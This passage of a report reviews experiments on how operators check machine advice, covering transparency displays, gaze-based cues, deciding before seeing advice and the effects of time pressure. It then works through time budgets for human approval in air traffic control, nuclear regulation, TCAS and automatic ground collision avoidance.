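Participants decided correctly about 70 percent of the time without any help and about 80 percent of the time with context, explanation or both. Their final agreement with the aid did not differ significantly between groups, but explanations made people slightly more likely to abandon their own decision for the aid's. Those who saw the context were better at identifying the conditions in which the aid failed. Participants with help still relied on the aid too much, agreeing with it in roughly 40 percent of the cases in which it was wrong.

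The explanations may have encouraged deference because the aid also gave them for wrong verdicts, citing charts that were ambiguous or contradicted the verdict. The context was the same whether the aid was right or wrong, and it included the weather, which participants needed to know to predict the aid's failures. A controller's aid could also list the flight plan, winds and altitudes behind a prediction, which Article 14 largely leaves out. In *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, Daronnat (2022) likewise found that descriptive explanations affected participants more positively than prescriptive ones.

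Several features of the experiment weaken the comparison. Srivastava and Feigh took the data for the groups with no help and with context alone from their earlier experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned to get context or an explanation. People who saw the context also had to judge whether conditions were safe enough for a landing, and then learned the aid's answer, which was always correct. Either the extra practice or the extra reliable information could account for some of their advantage.

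The statistics also need caution. For changes of mind, the paper reports an F value of 3.469 with a probability far below 0.0001, but that F value corresponds to a probability of about 0.02. The test also shows only whether the four groups differed in some way, not whether context beat explanation. The claim that context is better than nothing has firmer support. In *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2024) found that context improved awareness and performance, reduced over-reliance and helped people recognise the aid's limits.

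Both methods made the task more mentally demanding but hardly more frustrating, and participants took longer when they had more to read. They were not under time pressure, but a controller could not study three extra screens for every conflict. A short summary of the aid's inputs might be enough, because in another of the group's experiments the benefits held whether the context was detailed or abstract.

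### Will operators use the advice?

Transparency achieves little if operators ignore the aid. MAHALO, a European research project, built a machine-learning system to detect and resolve conflicts between aircraft, and studied how controllers responded to it. One idea was to match the system's advice to each controller's way of working. With the two airliners, one controller might usually turn the aircraft behind, while another would change an altitude. An aid that modelled these habits could suggest a familiar solution to each controller.

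According to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, controllers were more open to a system whose solutions matched their own preferences and that did not add to their workload. They were less willing to accept every solution or to base decisions on the system's output without inspecting it. Stefano Bonelli, the project's coordinator, emphasizes trust because controllers who don't trust a system won't use it.

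Controllers' reluctance to accept advice they haven't checked is at least as valuable for oversight as their openness to advice. Familiar advice should be quick to check, because the controller already knows what a good version looks like. But an aid that copies a controller's habits may copy the bad ones too, and the controller is unlikely to question a mistake they would have made themselves. Such an aid also provides less of the benefit of a second opinion. Higher acceptance is therefore evidence of better decisions only if the experimenters also count the bad solutions that controllers accept.

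A study of process control found that operators chose between an AI system and the instructions they already had. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe an experiment in which 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three equipment failures. One group had paper procedures and an unranked list of alarms. A second had the same paper procedures and alarms ranked by importance. A third had ranked alarms and on-screen procedures, and a fourth had both of these plus an AI system that suggested what to do.

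Ranking the alarms helped noticeably. Participants without ranking reacted more slowly, opened more displays than they needed and sometimes followed the wrong procedure because they couldn't tell which of the plant's 80 alarms mattered most. Ranking is a simple form of transparency that doesn't require AI. With on-screen procedures, participants didn't have to search through a paper document, though some still lost time when one procedure referred them to another.

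Participants had mixed reactions to the AI system. Several did not notice its suggestions at once, and some skipped crucial steps while following them. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they had no time to work through a procedure properly. Those who tried to follow both sometimes became confused because the two sources seemed to conflict, and then tended to stop using the AI. Following two accounts of the same task therefore takes more attention than following one, even when both are correct.

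Amazu and colleagues also describe a participant who pressed the emergency shutdown button instead of the button that closed a window, because both were blue. Interface faults like this can matter more than the kind of advice the system gives. Their paper reports observations and design lessons but doesn't compare the groups statistically, so readers can't tell from it how much the AI system helped or hurt overall.

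Evidence from users is scarce in this field. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, examined 25 recent studies that dealt with awareness, trust or explainability. Only 11 took a user-centred approach to testing, and only three covered all three topics. Designers therefore have very few studies to consult on whether a more explainable aid also makes operators more aware and helps them trust it appropriately.

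### Tracking the operator's eyes

Operators can miss information even on a well-designed screen if they are looking at the wrong part of it. An aid with an eye tracker can detect where they are looking and point out what they have missed. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested such an aid with 25 military students, who each commanded a simulated mission to protect a convoy. Three semi-autonomous drones searched for enemy missiles while the commander followed four large displays and decided when to stop the convoy, reroute it or reassign a drone.

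If a critical event occurred, such as the loss of a drone, and the commander did not look at it within three seconds, the main display showed a warning message, a change of colour or a blinking box. If the commander was already looking at the right area, the aid added no cue. Limiting cues in this way is useful because they compete for attention. Jei and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were better at finding the important elements of a military scene when software highlighted only those elements than when it highlighted every person and vehicle.

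Each student ran one mission with the cues and one without. The researchers scored the missions out of 100, with half the points for the convoy's remaining health and the rest for speed and for reporting late air strikes. Overall, scores were higher with the cues, but only students who had the cues in their second mission showed a clear gain. Students who had the cues first did about equally well in both missions.

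Practice could produce this pattern. Suppose the cues add five points to a student's score and practice from one mission adds another five. Students who get the cues second gain ten points. Students who get them first lose five points when the cues disappear but gain five from practice, so their score stays the same. The result is therefore compatible both with an aid that helps everyone and with one that helps only people who already know the task. Jei and colleagues recommend an experiment with separate groups to distinguish between these explanations.

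The cues did not significantly change how quickly commanders made their first decision after an interruption. In interviews, 88 percent of the students said they had not noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues see this as a good sign, because people in earlier studies found conspicuous cues annoying. It is also puzzling, since the cues were meant to attract attention. The researchers suggest that information can influence people's decisions without their being conscious of it, but agree that this needs more research. They did not measure workload, so it is unknown whether the cues required extra mental effort.

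The equipment also needed calibrating before every mission, and calibration failed for two students. It tracked gaze only on the main display, so someone looking at another screen could miss both the event and the cue. The researchers are now testing sound cues. A harder problem is that people can look at information without taking it in, as Manzey and colleagues found in the life-support experiment. An aid that relies on gaze would not alert a controller who stared at the two airliners while thinking about a third.

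### Making the operator judge first

Designers can also require the operator to do some of the thinking before the work continues. This deliberate friction slows people down so that they don't approve advice automatically. For example, the aid might mark the two airliners as a conflict but hide its proposed heading until the controller has chosen which one to turn. The controller can then compare that choice with the aid's and, if they differ, has a reason to find out why.

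Amazu and colleagues recommend something close to this for control rooms. They advise designers not to show the AI's suggestions immediately, to let operators choose whether to see them, and to encourage operators to rely on their own judgement first. They drew this advice from what they saw in the experiment and did not test it. It also sits awkwardly with one of their own observations, that some participants wanted the AI precisely when time was short. (Whether advice should come before or after the operator's judgement in those conditions is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

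The Mars experiment required every participant to decide before seeing the aid's verdict. It had no comparison group that saw the verdict first, so it can't show what effect this requirement had. Deciding first did not always stop participants from deferring to the aid, since some still switched to its verdict.

Srivastava and Feigh did vary a second kind of friction. Some participants had to mark each of the six charts as good, bad or "maybe" before deciding, while others only looked at them. Marking the charts added more time than anything else in the experiment. Its benefit is unclear, because the paper's table lists a significant effect on correct decisions but its text reports none. A controller who had to rate every input for every conflict would face a similar delay many times an hour, so friction makes most sense for the few decisions where a mistake would be serious.

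In a different arrangement, the operator proposes a solution and the machine checks it. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, a perspective article on power grids, railways and air traffic. For instance, when a delay disrupts the timetable, a railway dispatcher could suggest a new plan and an AI assistant could validate it. In the radar room, the controller would enter a heading for one of the airliners, and the aid would warn if the turn led towards a third aircraft. The controller couldn't approve a solution without thinking, because they would have to come up with it themselves, and they would keep practising the skill they need when the aid stops working. However, they would lose the aid's help in finding solutions they hadn't considered, and would spend longer on each conflict than if they accepted a ready-made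 heading.

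## What does time pressure do to an operator's checking of machine advice?

Choosing a heading before seeing the aid's proposal takes time the controller may not have. People in a hurry might check advice less and accept more of it, or they might ignore it because considering it also takes time. Experiments have found both reactions, and which one occurs depends a good deal on whether the advice arrives before or after the person has formed an opinion.

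### Luggage screening in 4.5 or 9 seconds

Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey (2020) ran two laboratory experiments in which participants screened X-rays of luggage. Every participant had 4.5 seconds to inspect some of the images and 9 seconds for others. Some worked without help, some had a highly reliable aid, and some had a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the aid gave advice before the participant inspected the image. In the second, it gave advice after the inspection but before the participant made the final decision.

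The shorter time limit harmed performance both with and without an aid when the advice came first, but only without an aid when the advice came afterwards. A plausible reason is that participants who got the advice afterwards could spend the whole 4.5 seconds on the image and consider the advice separately. However, the two orders were tested in separate experiments, so other differences could have contributed.

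Neither experiment found that time pressure improved performance. In most conditions, people using the aid did worse than the aid would have done alone. Late advice protected people from the effects of time pressure, but adding a person still did not improve on the aid alone.

Two later experiments help to explain this. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had participants search a simulated medical image for target letters, and tracked their search by mouse movements. Without an aid, participants under time pressure were worse at telling whether an image contained a target. With a highly reliable aid, time pressure did not measurably hurt their performance. But participants searched less when they were hurried, and also when they had the aid. Their performance held up because the aid was good, even though they checked it less. Participants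 and the aid together again did worse than the aid alone, with or without time pressure.

An organisation that records only the accuracy of decisions would miss this decline in checking. It would need to record what people looked at, as Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey did in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* by making participants uncover each X-ray with the mouse.

According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Rice and Keller reported in 2009 that time pressure can also help people who use a highly reliable aid. People with plenty of time tended to ignore the aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice and did as well as the aid alone or better.

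Time pressure can raise an operator's accuracy even as it weakens their checking, so higher accuracy is poor evidence of oversight. Suppose, with invented figures, that a controller with plenty of time accepts 90 percent of an aid's correct conflict warnings and rejects 60 percent of its false ones. In a hurry, the same controller accepts 97 percent of the correct warnings but rejects only 30 percent of the false ones. If 95 percent of the warnings are correct, haste raises the controller's accuracy from 88.5 percent (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.60) to about 94 percent. If only 60 percent are correct, haste lowers it from 78 percent to about 70 percent. In both cases, the hurried controller rejects half as many false warnings.

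### Twelve seconds instead of 25

A clearer display might offset time pressure by letting operators check advice faster. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested this with a task much like the one in Mercado and colleagues' transparency experiment. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to choose the best uninhabited vehicle for each mission by accepting or rejecting an aid's advice.

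Under the shorter limit of 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and reported a heavier workload. A more transparent display improved accuracy but did not cancel the harm from the shorter limit. Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can interfere with how people process the extra information. A controller with 12 seconds may still be better off with the transparent display, but the display's designers can't assume that results from an unhurried trial will apply under time pressure.

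*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) cites this experiment as evidence that hurried people detect fewer of an aid's errors. In the paper's own experiment, 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators who had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. In some scenarios the right choice was obvious. In others, an attack would eliminate enemies but endanger civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants made some decisions alone and others with an AI recommendation, which they saw after reviewing the scenario.

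After each decision, participants rated how responsible they felt for it, from −100 to 100. The average was 75 without the AI and 69 with it. It was 73 with a 15-second time limit and 71 with a 4-second limit. The effect of the time limit is statistically significant but small. Salatino and colleagues connect it with over-reliance on AI, but their results do not establish that link. They report no effect of the time limit on how often participants attacked, and the share of attacks would not show whether people had followed bad advice. The experiment is better evidence of how people feel about hurried decisions than of how well they check those decisions.

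### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff on the routine task of estimating the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. The estimate matters because some genetic tests are reliable only if the sample contains enough tumour DNA.

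Participants judged 20 images without help. Two weeks later they judged the same images with an AI model's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from a real model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and considerably off on many of the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. Of the 560 estimates that participants made with the AI, 38 had been correct in the first round and became wrong in the second, when the AI was also wrong. That is a rate of about 7 percent. In 29 other cases the AI's advice led to the correction of a wrong estimate. At the threshold, then, changes of mind did slightly more harm than good, although the AI reduced the average error over all images. (Without the countdown, it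 fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7.)

Wrong advice overturned a correct estimate 19 times in 280 with the countdown and 19 times in 280 without it. The resulting errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure seems to make automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The difference in severity could easily be due to chance, since each average comes from only 19 cases and the errors varied widely, and the researchers did not test it for statistical significance. With so few cases, the experiment could also have missed a real change in frequency.

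Firmer evidence comes from how far participants moved their estimates towards the AI's. The researchers divided the change in a participant's estimate by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the AI's estimate. Someone who went from 20 percent to 40 when the AI's estimate was 60 would score 20/(20 + 20), or 0.5. The average score rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference. But the score also counts movement away from the AI's estimate. Someone who went from 20 percent to 10 in the same case would score 10/(50 + 10), or about 0.17. If hurried estimates are more erratic, the score could rise without more reliance on the AI.

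*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people moved toward the AI's estimate by modelling each final estimate as a weighted combination of the person's first estimate and the AI's. The AI's weight was larger under time pressure, though the person's own estimate still counted for slightly more. This is better evidence of the AI's influence, but not conclusive, because two competent estimates of the same cells will tend to agree even if neither influences the other. People with more professional experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI.

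In a further analysis of the same data, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) found that participants stayed closer to the AI's advice when it matched their own earlier, mistaken estimate. The researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen this tendency, but it appeared to weaken it, even though hurried participants relied more on the AI in general. The three papers describe the same 28 people, so they should count as a single experiment.

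### Twelve simulated trauma cases

Unlike a pathologist, who has the whole image from the start, an emergency department team receives information about an injured patient while already treating them. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, using 12 cases from the records of a children's hospital in Washington. The participants were 35 medical providers from six hospital systems, nearly all of them physicians or surgeons. For each case, they listened to a spoken report that lasted a minute and a half on average. They had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide which urgent treatments the patient needed. The researchers analysed two of these decisions, on blood transfusion and neurosurgery.

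Participants had no aid in three of the cases. In another three, a display collected the findings as they came in and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the display also gave a risk prediction and a recommendation for each of the two treatments at the end of the report. Nine of these 12 recommendations were right and three were deliberately wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
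|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendations against no aid | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information alone against no aid | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendations against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

For a physician who is right 55 percent of the time without help, an odds ratio of 1.80 would raise that to about 69 percent. Only this first comparison, in which information with recommendations beat no aid, is statistically significant. The experiment found no significant difference between the two displays, so it doesn't establish that the recommendations caused the improvement. Neither display made participants slower.

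The timing of the answers raises a further doubt. In about a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, the participant had answered and moved on before it appeared. Among final answers chosen while the report was still running, 64 percent were right with recommendations and 55 percent with information alone, although the two displays were identical until the recommendation appeared. Recommendations could widen this gap by prompting people to replace wrong early answers, which would remove those answers from the comparison. But only 16 answers changed from wrong to right after a recommendation appeared, so part of the gap probably has another cause.

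The clinicians resisted bad advice fairly well. Of the 71 decisions in which they saw a wrong recommendation, only two changed from right to wrong. They also resisted good advice, leaving 51 wrong answers unchanged after a correct recommendation. Twelve participants said they ignored the recommendations altogether. Some worried about the legal consequences of overruling such a system in practice. The experiment did not reproduce that pressure, which would give them a reason to defer to the system.

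Every case had the same kind of time limit, so the experiment cannot show how much harm the limit did. Participants ran out of time in only eight of 816 decisions, so the pressure may have been milder than in a real resuscitation.

### Should the advice come first or second?

Two experiments with non-experts seem to contradict each other on whether people follow a machine more when they are rushed. Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, had 47 people recruited online predict whether students would pass or fail a course. Participants saw the AI's prediction together with the student's details, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed a correct prediction to see whether people would notice. Participants disagreed with these false predictions more often when they had more time, 48 percent of the time with 10 seconds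 and 67 percent with 25.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found the reverse. Their participants worked on spatial puzzles and estimated quantities. They answered once on their own, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The more time they had for the final answer, the more likely they were to follow the AI. (Changing the time for the first answer had different effects in the two tasks.)

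Mastrianni and colleagues point to anchoring, an explanation that fits both results. People tend to start from the first answer they have and adjust it as they consider more evidence, but adjusting takes effort, so they often stop too early. The first answer came from the machine in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment and from the person in Cao and colleagues' experiment. In both, people with less time stayed closer to that answer.

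Rastogi and colleagues describe anchoring as giving one source of evidence too much weight when combining several. Suppose the controller judges from the traffic that a safe pass is four times as likely as a conflict. The aid then warns of a conflict, and its record is good enough that the warning should triple the odds of one. A controller who weighs both correctly multiplies the odds of 1 to 4 by 3, gets 3 to 4, and still expects a safe pass. In their model, anchoring raises the factor for the advice to a power greater than one. If the power is 2, the controller multiplies by 3², gets odds of 9 to 4, and believes the warning.

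One remedy based on the model is to give people more time when the machine is unsure. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with 479 people. Some groups had 25 seconds for predictions in which the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds for the others. When the AI had low confidence and was wrong, people who got the extra time without being told why were right in 37.5 percent of cases, hardly more than the 36.4 percent for people who had 17.5 seconds for every prediction. Those who were also told that the AI's confidence was low were right in 43.8 percent, and people without the AI were right in 61.8 percent. Extra time is therefore a weak remedy unless people know they have a reason to doubt the advice. Over all cases, the groups that had the AI were about equally accurate.

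Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, compared people who saw an AI's advice along with a problem to people who saw it only after giving a first answer. Participants recruited online solved logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one the other 20 percent. In the larger of two experiments, with 316 people, those under time pressure saw one clock counting down the 20-minute session and another showing the recommended one minute per puzzle.

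| Condition | Accuracy score | Seconds per puzzle | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clock, advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| No clock, advice second | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Clock, advice first | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Clock, advice second | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without time pressure, it made no significant difference whether people saw the machine's advice first. Under time pressure, those who saw it first were considerably faster and about as accurate, but they followed more of the bad advice. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing the advice first gives the better balance of speed and accuracy when people are under time pressure.

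That conclusion depends on how serious a mistake is. At these average speeds, someone who saw the advice first would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes, and someone who saw it second would finish about 22. The faster person would earn roughly five more points for correct answers but follow about seven pieces of bad advice instead of four. Seeing the advice first is better if every puzzle matters equally, but some conflicts between aircraft matter more than others.

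Rieger and Manzey's result favoured advice afterwards, but it does not necessarily conflict with this. They fixed the time for inspecting each image, so seeing the advice early could not help anyone finish sooner. They also measured how much harm a shorter limit did under each order, while Swaroop and colleagues compared the orders with each other. Both results are compatible with the view that judging first protects a person's own opinion but takes extra time unless the schedule already allows for it.

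People who judge first may also dismiss good advice because they have already committed themselves to an answer. Mastrianni and colleagues cite research in which judging first made people less likely to accept recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right. The time added by the extra step also varies with the task. Swaroop and colleagues report that *Who Goes First?* (2022) found no difference between the two orders in the time people spent reading X-rays.

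The best order for presenting advice may depend on the person as well as the time available. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues separated participants who often followed bad advice from those who seldom did. On hard puzzles under time pressure, getting the advice second raised accuracy from 55 to 70 percent among those who often followed bad advice. Those who seldom did were about as accurate with either order, but faster with advice first. An aid could therefore delay its proposal only for operators who rely on it too much, and only on difficult decisions. Nobody has shown that this works with controllers or physicians.

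### From single judgements to a whole shift

Most of these experiments divide work into separate items, each with its own time limit. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) is an exception. Its 393 participants had 10 or 30 minutes to read a set of conflicting documents and write a reasoned decision on a civic question. With 10 minutes, those who could use a chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone, but with 30 minutes, those who began alone wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, so they probably could not have told which arrangement worked better for them. However, the experiment measured the quality of the finished work, not whether people caught the chatbot's errors.

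Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied a task closer to an operator's job. Their participants planned a missile strike by matching missiles to missions, and the time requirements changed towards the end to put them under pressure. The participants then used the automation significantly more often, but the researchers found no significant change in how they solved the problem. Someone who asks a machine for more help has therefore not necessarily stopped thinking.

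The best-supported finding is that people without an aid decide less accurately when they are hurried. There is also fairly good evidence that a reliable aid can offset some of this loss, and that people who see its advice first catch fewer of its errors as time gets shorter. The size of these effects in experts is much less certain. Mastrianni and colleagues note that none of the participants in the experiments by Rastogi, Cao, Swaroop and their colleagues were experts in the task. Mastrianni and colleagues studied expert clinicians but did not vary the time limit. The pathology experiment tested experts under different time limits, with 28 participants.

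The experiments that timed each item separately also could not measure much of what makes a controller's work hard. A controller can postpone one decision to deal with another, and spending ten seconds checking a heading takes that time away from the rest of the traffic. A mistake in one decision changes the situation for the next.

One result suggests that the effects of time pressure can last after the pressure ends. In their first experiment, with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues alternated five-minute periods with and without clocks. Once participants had worked against a clock, they kept working at much the same speed after it was removed, and behaved much as they had under pressure. If controllers do the same, a rush of traffic in the afternoon could leave them checking the aid's headings hastily in the quiet hour that follows.

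## When is there too little time for a person to approve every step?

A controller in a hurry can check a proposal less thoroughly, but reading it, comparing it with the traffic and speaking an instruction each take some minimum time. If these steps together take longer than the situation allows, the approval comes too late. A time budget compares the time available before a decision loses its value with the time a person needs to make it and carry it out. The person can run out of time because one decision has too many steps, or because decisions arrive faster than one person can make them.

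### Two invented calculations

Suppose the aid warns that the two airliners will come too close in 120 seconds. (All the figures in these two calculations are invented.) The controller takes 5 seconds to notice the warning, 10 to read the proposed heading, 30 to check it against the rest of the traffic and 10 to decide. The radio call, the pilot's readback and the turn take another 30. The total is 85 seconds, which leaves 35 to spare.

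Now suppose the controller must also approve the merged tracks, the predicted conflict and the list of possible remedies before the aid proposes a heading. At 15 seconds each, these three approvals bring the total to 130 seconds, and the airliners come too close 10 seconds before the controller has finished.

Times vary, so it isn't enough for the average to fit within the time available. If the total time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, the controller will sometimes be late even without the extra approvals.

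| Earlier steps approved | Average time needed | Time to spare | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 seconds | 35 seconds | 4% |
| One | 100 seconds | 20 seconds | 16% |
| Two | 115 seconds | 5 seconds | 40% |
| Three | 130 seconds | −10 seconds | 69% |

With two extra approvals, the procedure fits the budget on average and still fails in two cases out of five.

With an earlier warning of 180 seconds, all three approvals would fit with 50 seconds to spare. But predictions are less certain further ahead, so the controller would have to review more predicted conflicts that never develop. The controller could also approve some inputs before a conflict arises, for instance by confirming each flight plan as the aircraft enters the sector. That works for information that seldom changes, but not for recent changes such as a descent agreed by radio a minute ago.

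The volume of requests can also leave too little time. If each review takes 45 seconds, one person can do at most 80 an hour (3,600/45), with no breaks and no other work. If 90 requests arrive every hour, the backlog grows by ten an hour. After four hours, 40 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait half an hour.

Delays become serious well below 80 requests an hour because requests don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and the controller takes them in order, the average wait is ρs/(2(1 − ρ)), where s is the time per review and ρ is the share of the controller's time spent on reviews. At 40 requests an hour, ρ is 0.5 and the average wait is about 23 seconds. At 60 an hour it is 68 seconds, and at 72 it is more than three minutes. If each request could wait only 35 seconds, the average wait would exceed that limit above about 49 requests an hour. A controller who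 takes urgent requests first can do better, but has to glance at each one to know which are urgent.

The backlog may never appear, because people speed up. A controller can keep pace with 90 requests an hour by spending 40 seconds on each instead of 45, and with 160 by spending about 22. Judging by the laboratory results on time pressure, controllers are likely to save much of this time by checking less.

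### Thirty minutes in a nuclear control room

Nuclear regulators define the time budget most formally. They have to decide when a safety analysis may "credit" an operator's action, meaning rely on it to keep the plant safe. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance for its inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), says safety systems should start automatically in faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes. After such a system starts, the plant should need no human action for about half an hour.

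ONR's reason is that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they face stress and many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes do not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The figure is a design rule that requires engineers to build safety systems with enough capacity, such as cooling water, to manage without operators for a while. Nuclear designers therefore deal with a shortage of time mainly by increasing the time available.

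During those 30 minutes, operators may still start a safety system before the automation does, and they can step in if the system fails to work properly. They cannot switch it off while it is responding correctly to a signal that still requires it. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, the people who oversee high-risk AI should be able to override or stop it. ONR's arrangement makes sense for a system whose correct response engineers can define in advance, but it is harder to justify for an aid that might be turning an airliner the wrong way.

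The rule has exceptions. ONR might accept a faster response from a crane driver, who is already controlling the load, gets an unmistakable signal and always responds by stopping. Companies running older plants can also argue for earlier operator action case by case, but they must show that the action is simple and well rehearsed and that their time estimate allows for whatever else the operator is doing. ONR reminds inspectors that enough time does not make up for a bad display or poor training.

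The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review plan, NRC (2016), requires plant owners to show that the time available exceeds the time required, rather than setting a single minimum. Engineers work out the time available from how the plant behaves in the accident. They estimate the time required from small tasks, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and verifying that a valve is open. If the difference is under 30 minutes, NRC staff review the case more closely and expect at least two methods of checking the estimate.

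Operating crews then have to perform the action on a realistic simulator, and every crew must finish within the time available, with the required margin. If no manual approach succeeds, the NRC says designers should consider automation. Owners must also monitor whether operators can still do the job years later. The NRC warns that the intervals in a 1994 industry standard came from control rooms with analogue equipment and may not hold for digital ones. The current version, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers how to calculate, validate and track these times.

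One method the NRC accepts for setting the margin is to allow enough time to recover from any single plausible error. For the two airliners, the pilot could plausibly mishear the heading, and the controller would need another 30 seconds to repeat it. The 35 spare seconds cover this. Even one of the three extra approvals would leave only 20 seconds, so by this standard the aid could not require any of them.

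### Five seconds in a cockpit

If two aircraft get dangerously close despite the controllers' efforts, an onboard system called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) gives the pilots a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or level off. *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, describes the system as a last-resort safety net. Under international rules, pilots should respond to a first advisory within five seconds, according to *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss civil aviation office (BAZL), explains that pilots must obey at once even if a controller has told them to do something else.

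A 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows why the machine takes priority. A controller told a Russian airliner to descend while its collision-avoidance system, TCAS, was commanding a climb. The crew descended, as did a cargo jet following its own TCAS command, and 71 people died. The controller was in the loop but did not know what TCAS had commanded either crew to do.

TCAS selects the manoeuvre, and the pilot normally carries it out. The pilot is in the loop in the sense that the aircraft won't climb until someone moves the controls, but five seconds is enough time to react but hardly enough to evaluate the advice. US rules let a crew decline the manoeuvre if they judge it unsafe, or if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it.

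Pilots often don't follow TCAS advisories. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace to examine 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski) reports that, by the usual industry criteria, pilots followed only 38 percent of them. In 58 percent of cases, they did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. More pilots were complying after 12 seconds, but almost a third of advisories were still not followed correctly.

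The scoring is part of the problem. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute when TCAS tells it to climb at 1,500. A pilot who starts to pull up after five seconds, at the expected acceleration, can change the vertical speed by about 1,450 feet per minute in the next three seconds. At the eight-second check, the aircraft is therefore climbing at only about 450 feet per minute. Michalski and Drozdowski devised a second method that accounts for the aircraft's initial vertical speed. By this method, only about 5 percent of responses to climb and descend advisories were in the opposite direction, and about 40 percent were in the right direction but too weak.

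Pilots responded correctly to at most 33 percent of climb and descend advisories by either method, whether the researchers checked after 8, 12 or 16 seconds. The study did not investigate why, but some pilots may have had the other aircraft in sight. Still, the vertical distance between aircraft tended to be greater when pilots followed the advisory. Airbus offers a function that can fly the manoeuvre through the autopilot, which removes the delay while the pilot reacts.

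Controllers have even less time at this stage because they can act only through the pilots. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. According to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?*, controllers in the tower saw warnings at least 20 seconds beforehand and tried to alert both aircraft. In the invented time budget for the two airliners, carrying out a decision takes 30 seconds.

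### Fighter aircraft and cars

A fighter pilot about to hit the ground may have no time to approve a step, or may be unconscious. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain. The F-35 version first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot doesn't respond, the system steers the aircraft out of danger and then hands back control, Aerospace Testing International reports. Defence Blog notes that the system needs no action from the pilot but has an override. The pilot is therefore on the loop while conscious and out of it after passing out. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who passed out from the force of a turn in an F-16 and survived because the system pulled the aircraft up.

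Flying into the ground accounts for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). On its undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the collision avoidance system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and says it can prevent 98 percent of F-16 pilot deaths from these crashes. The list of saves doesn't include any cases in which the system pulled up unnecessarily, but an unnecessary climb usually does little harm compared with a crash.

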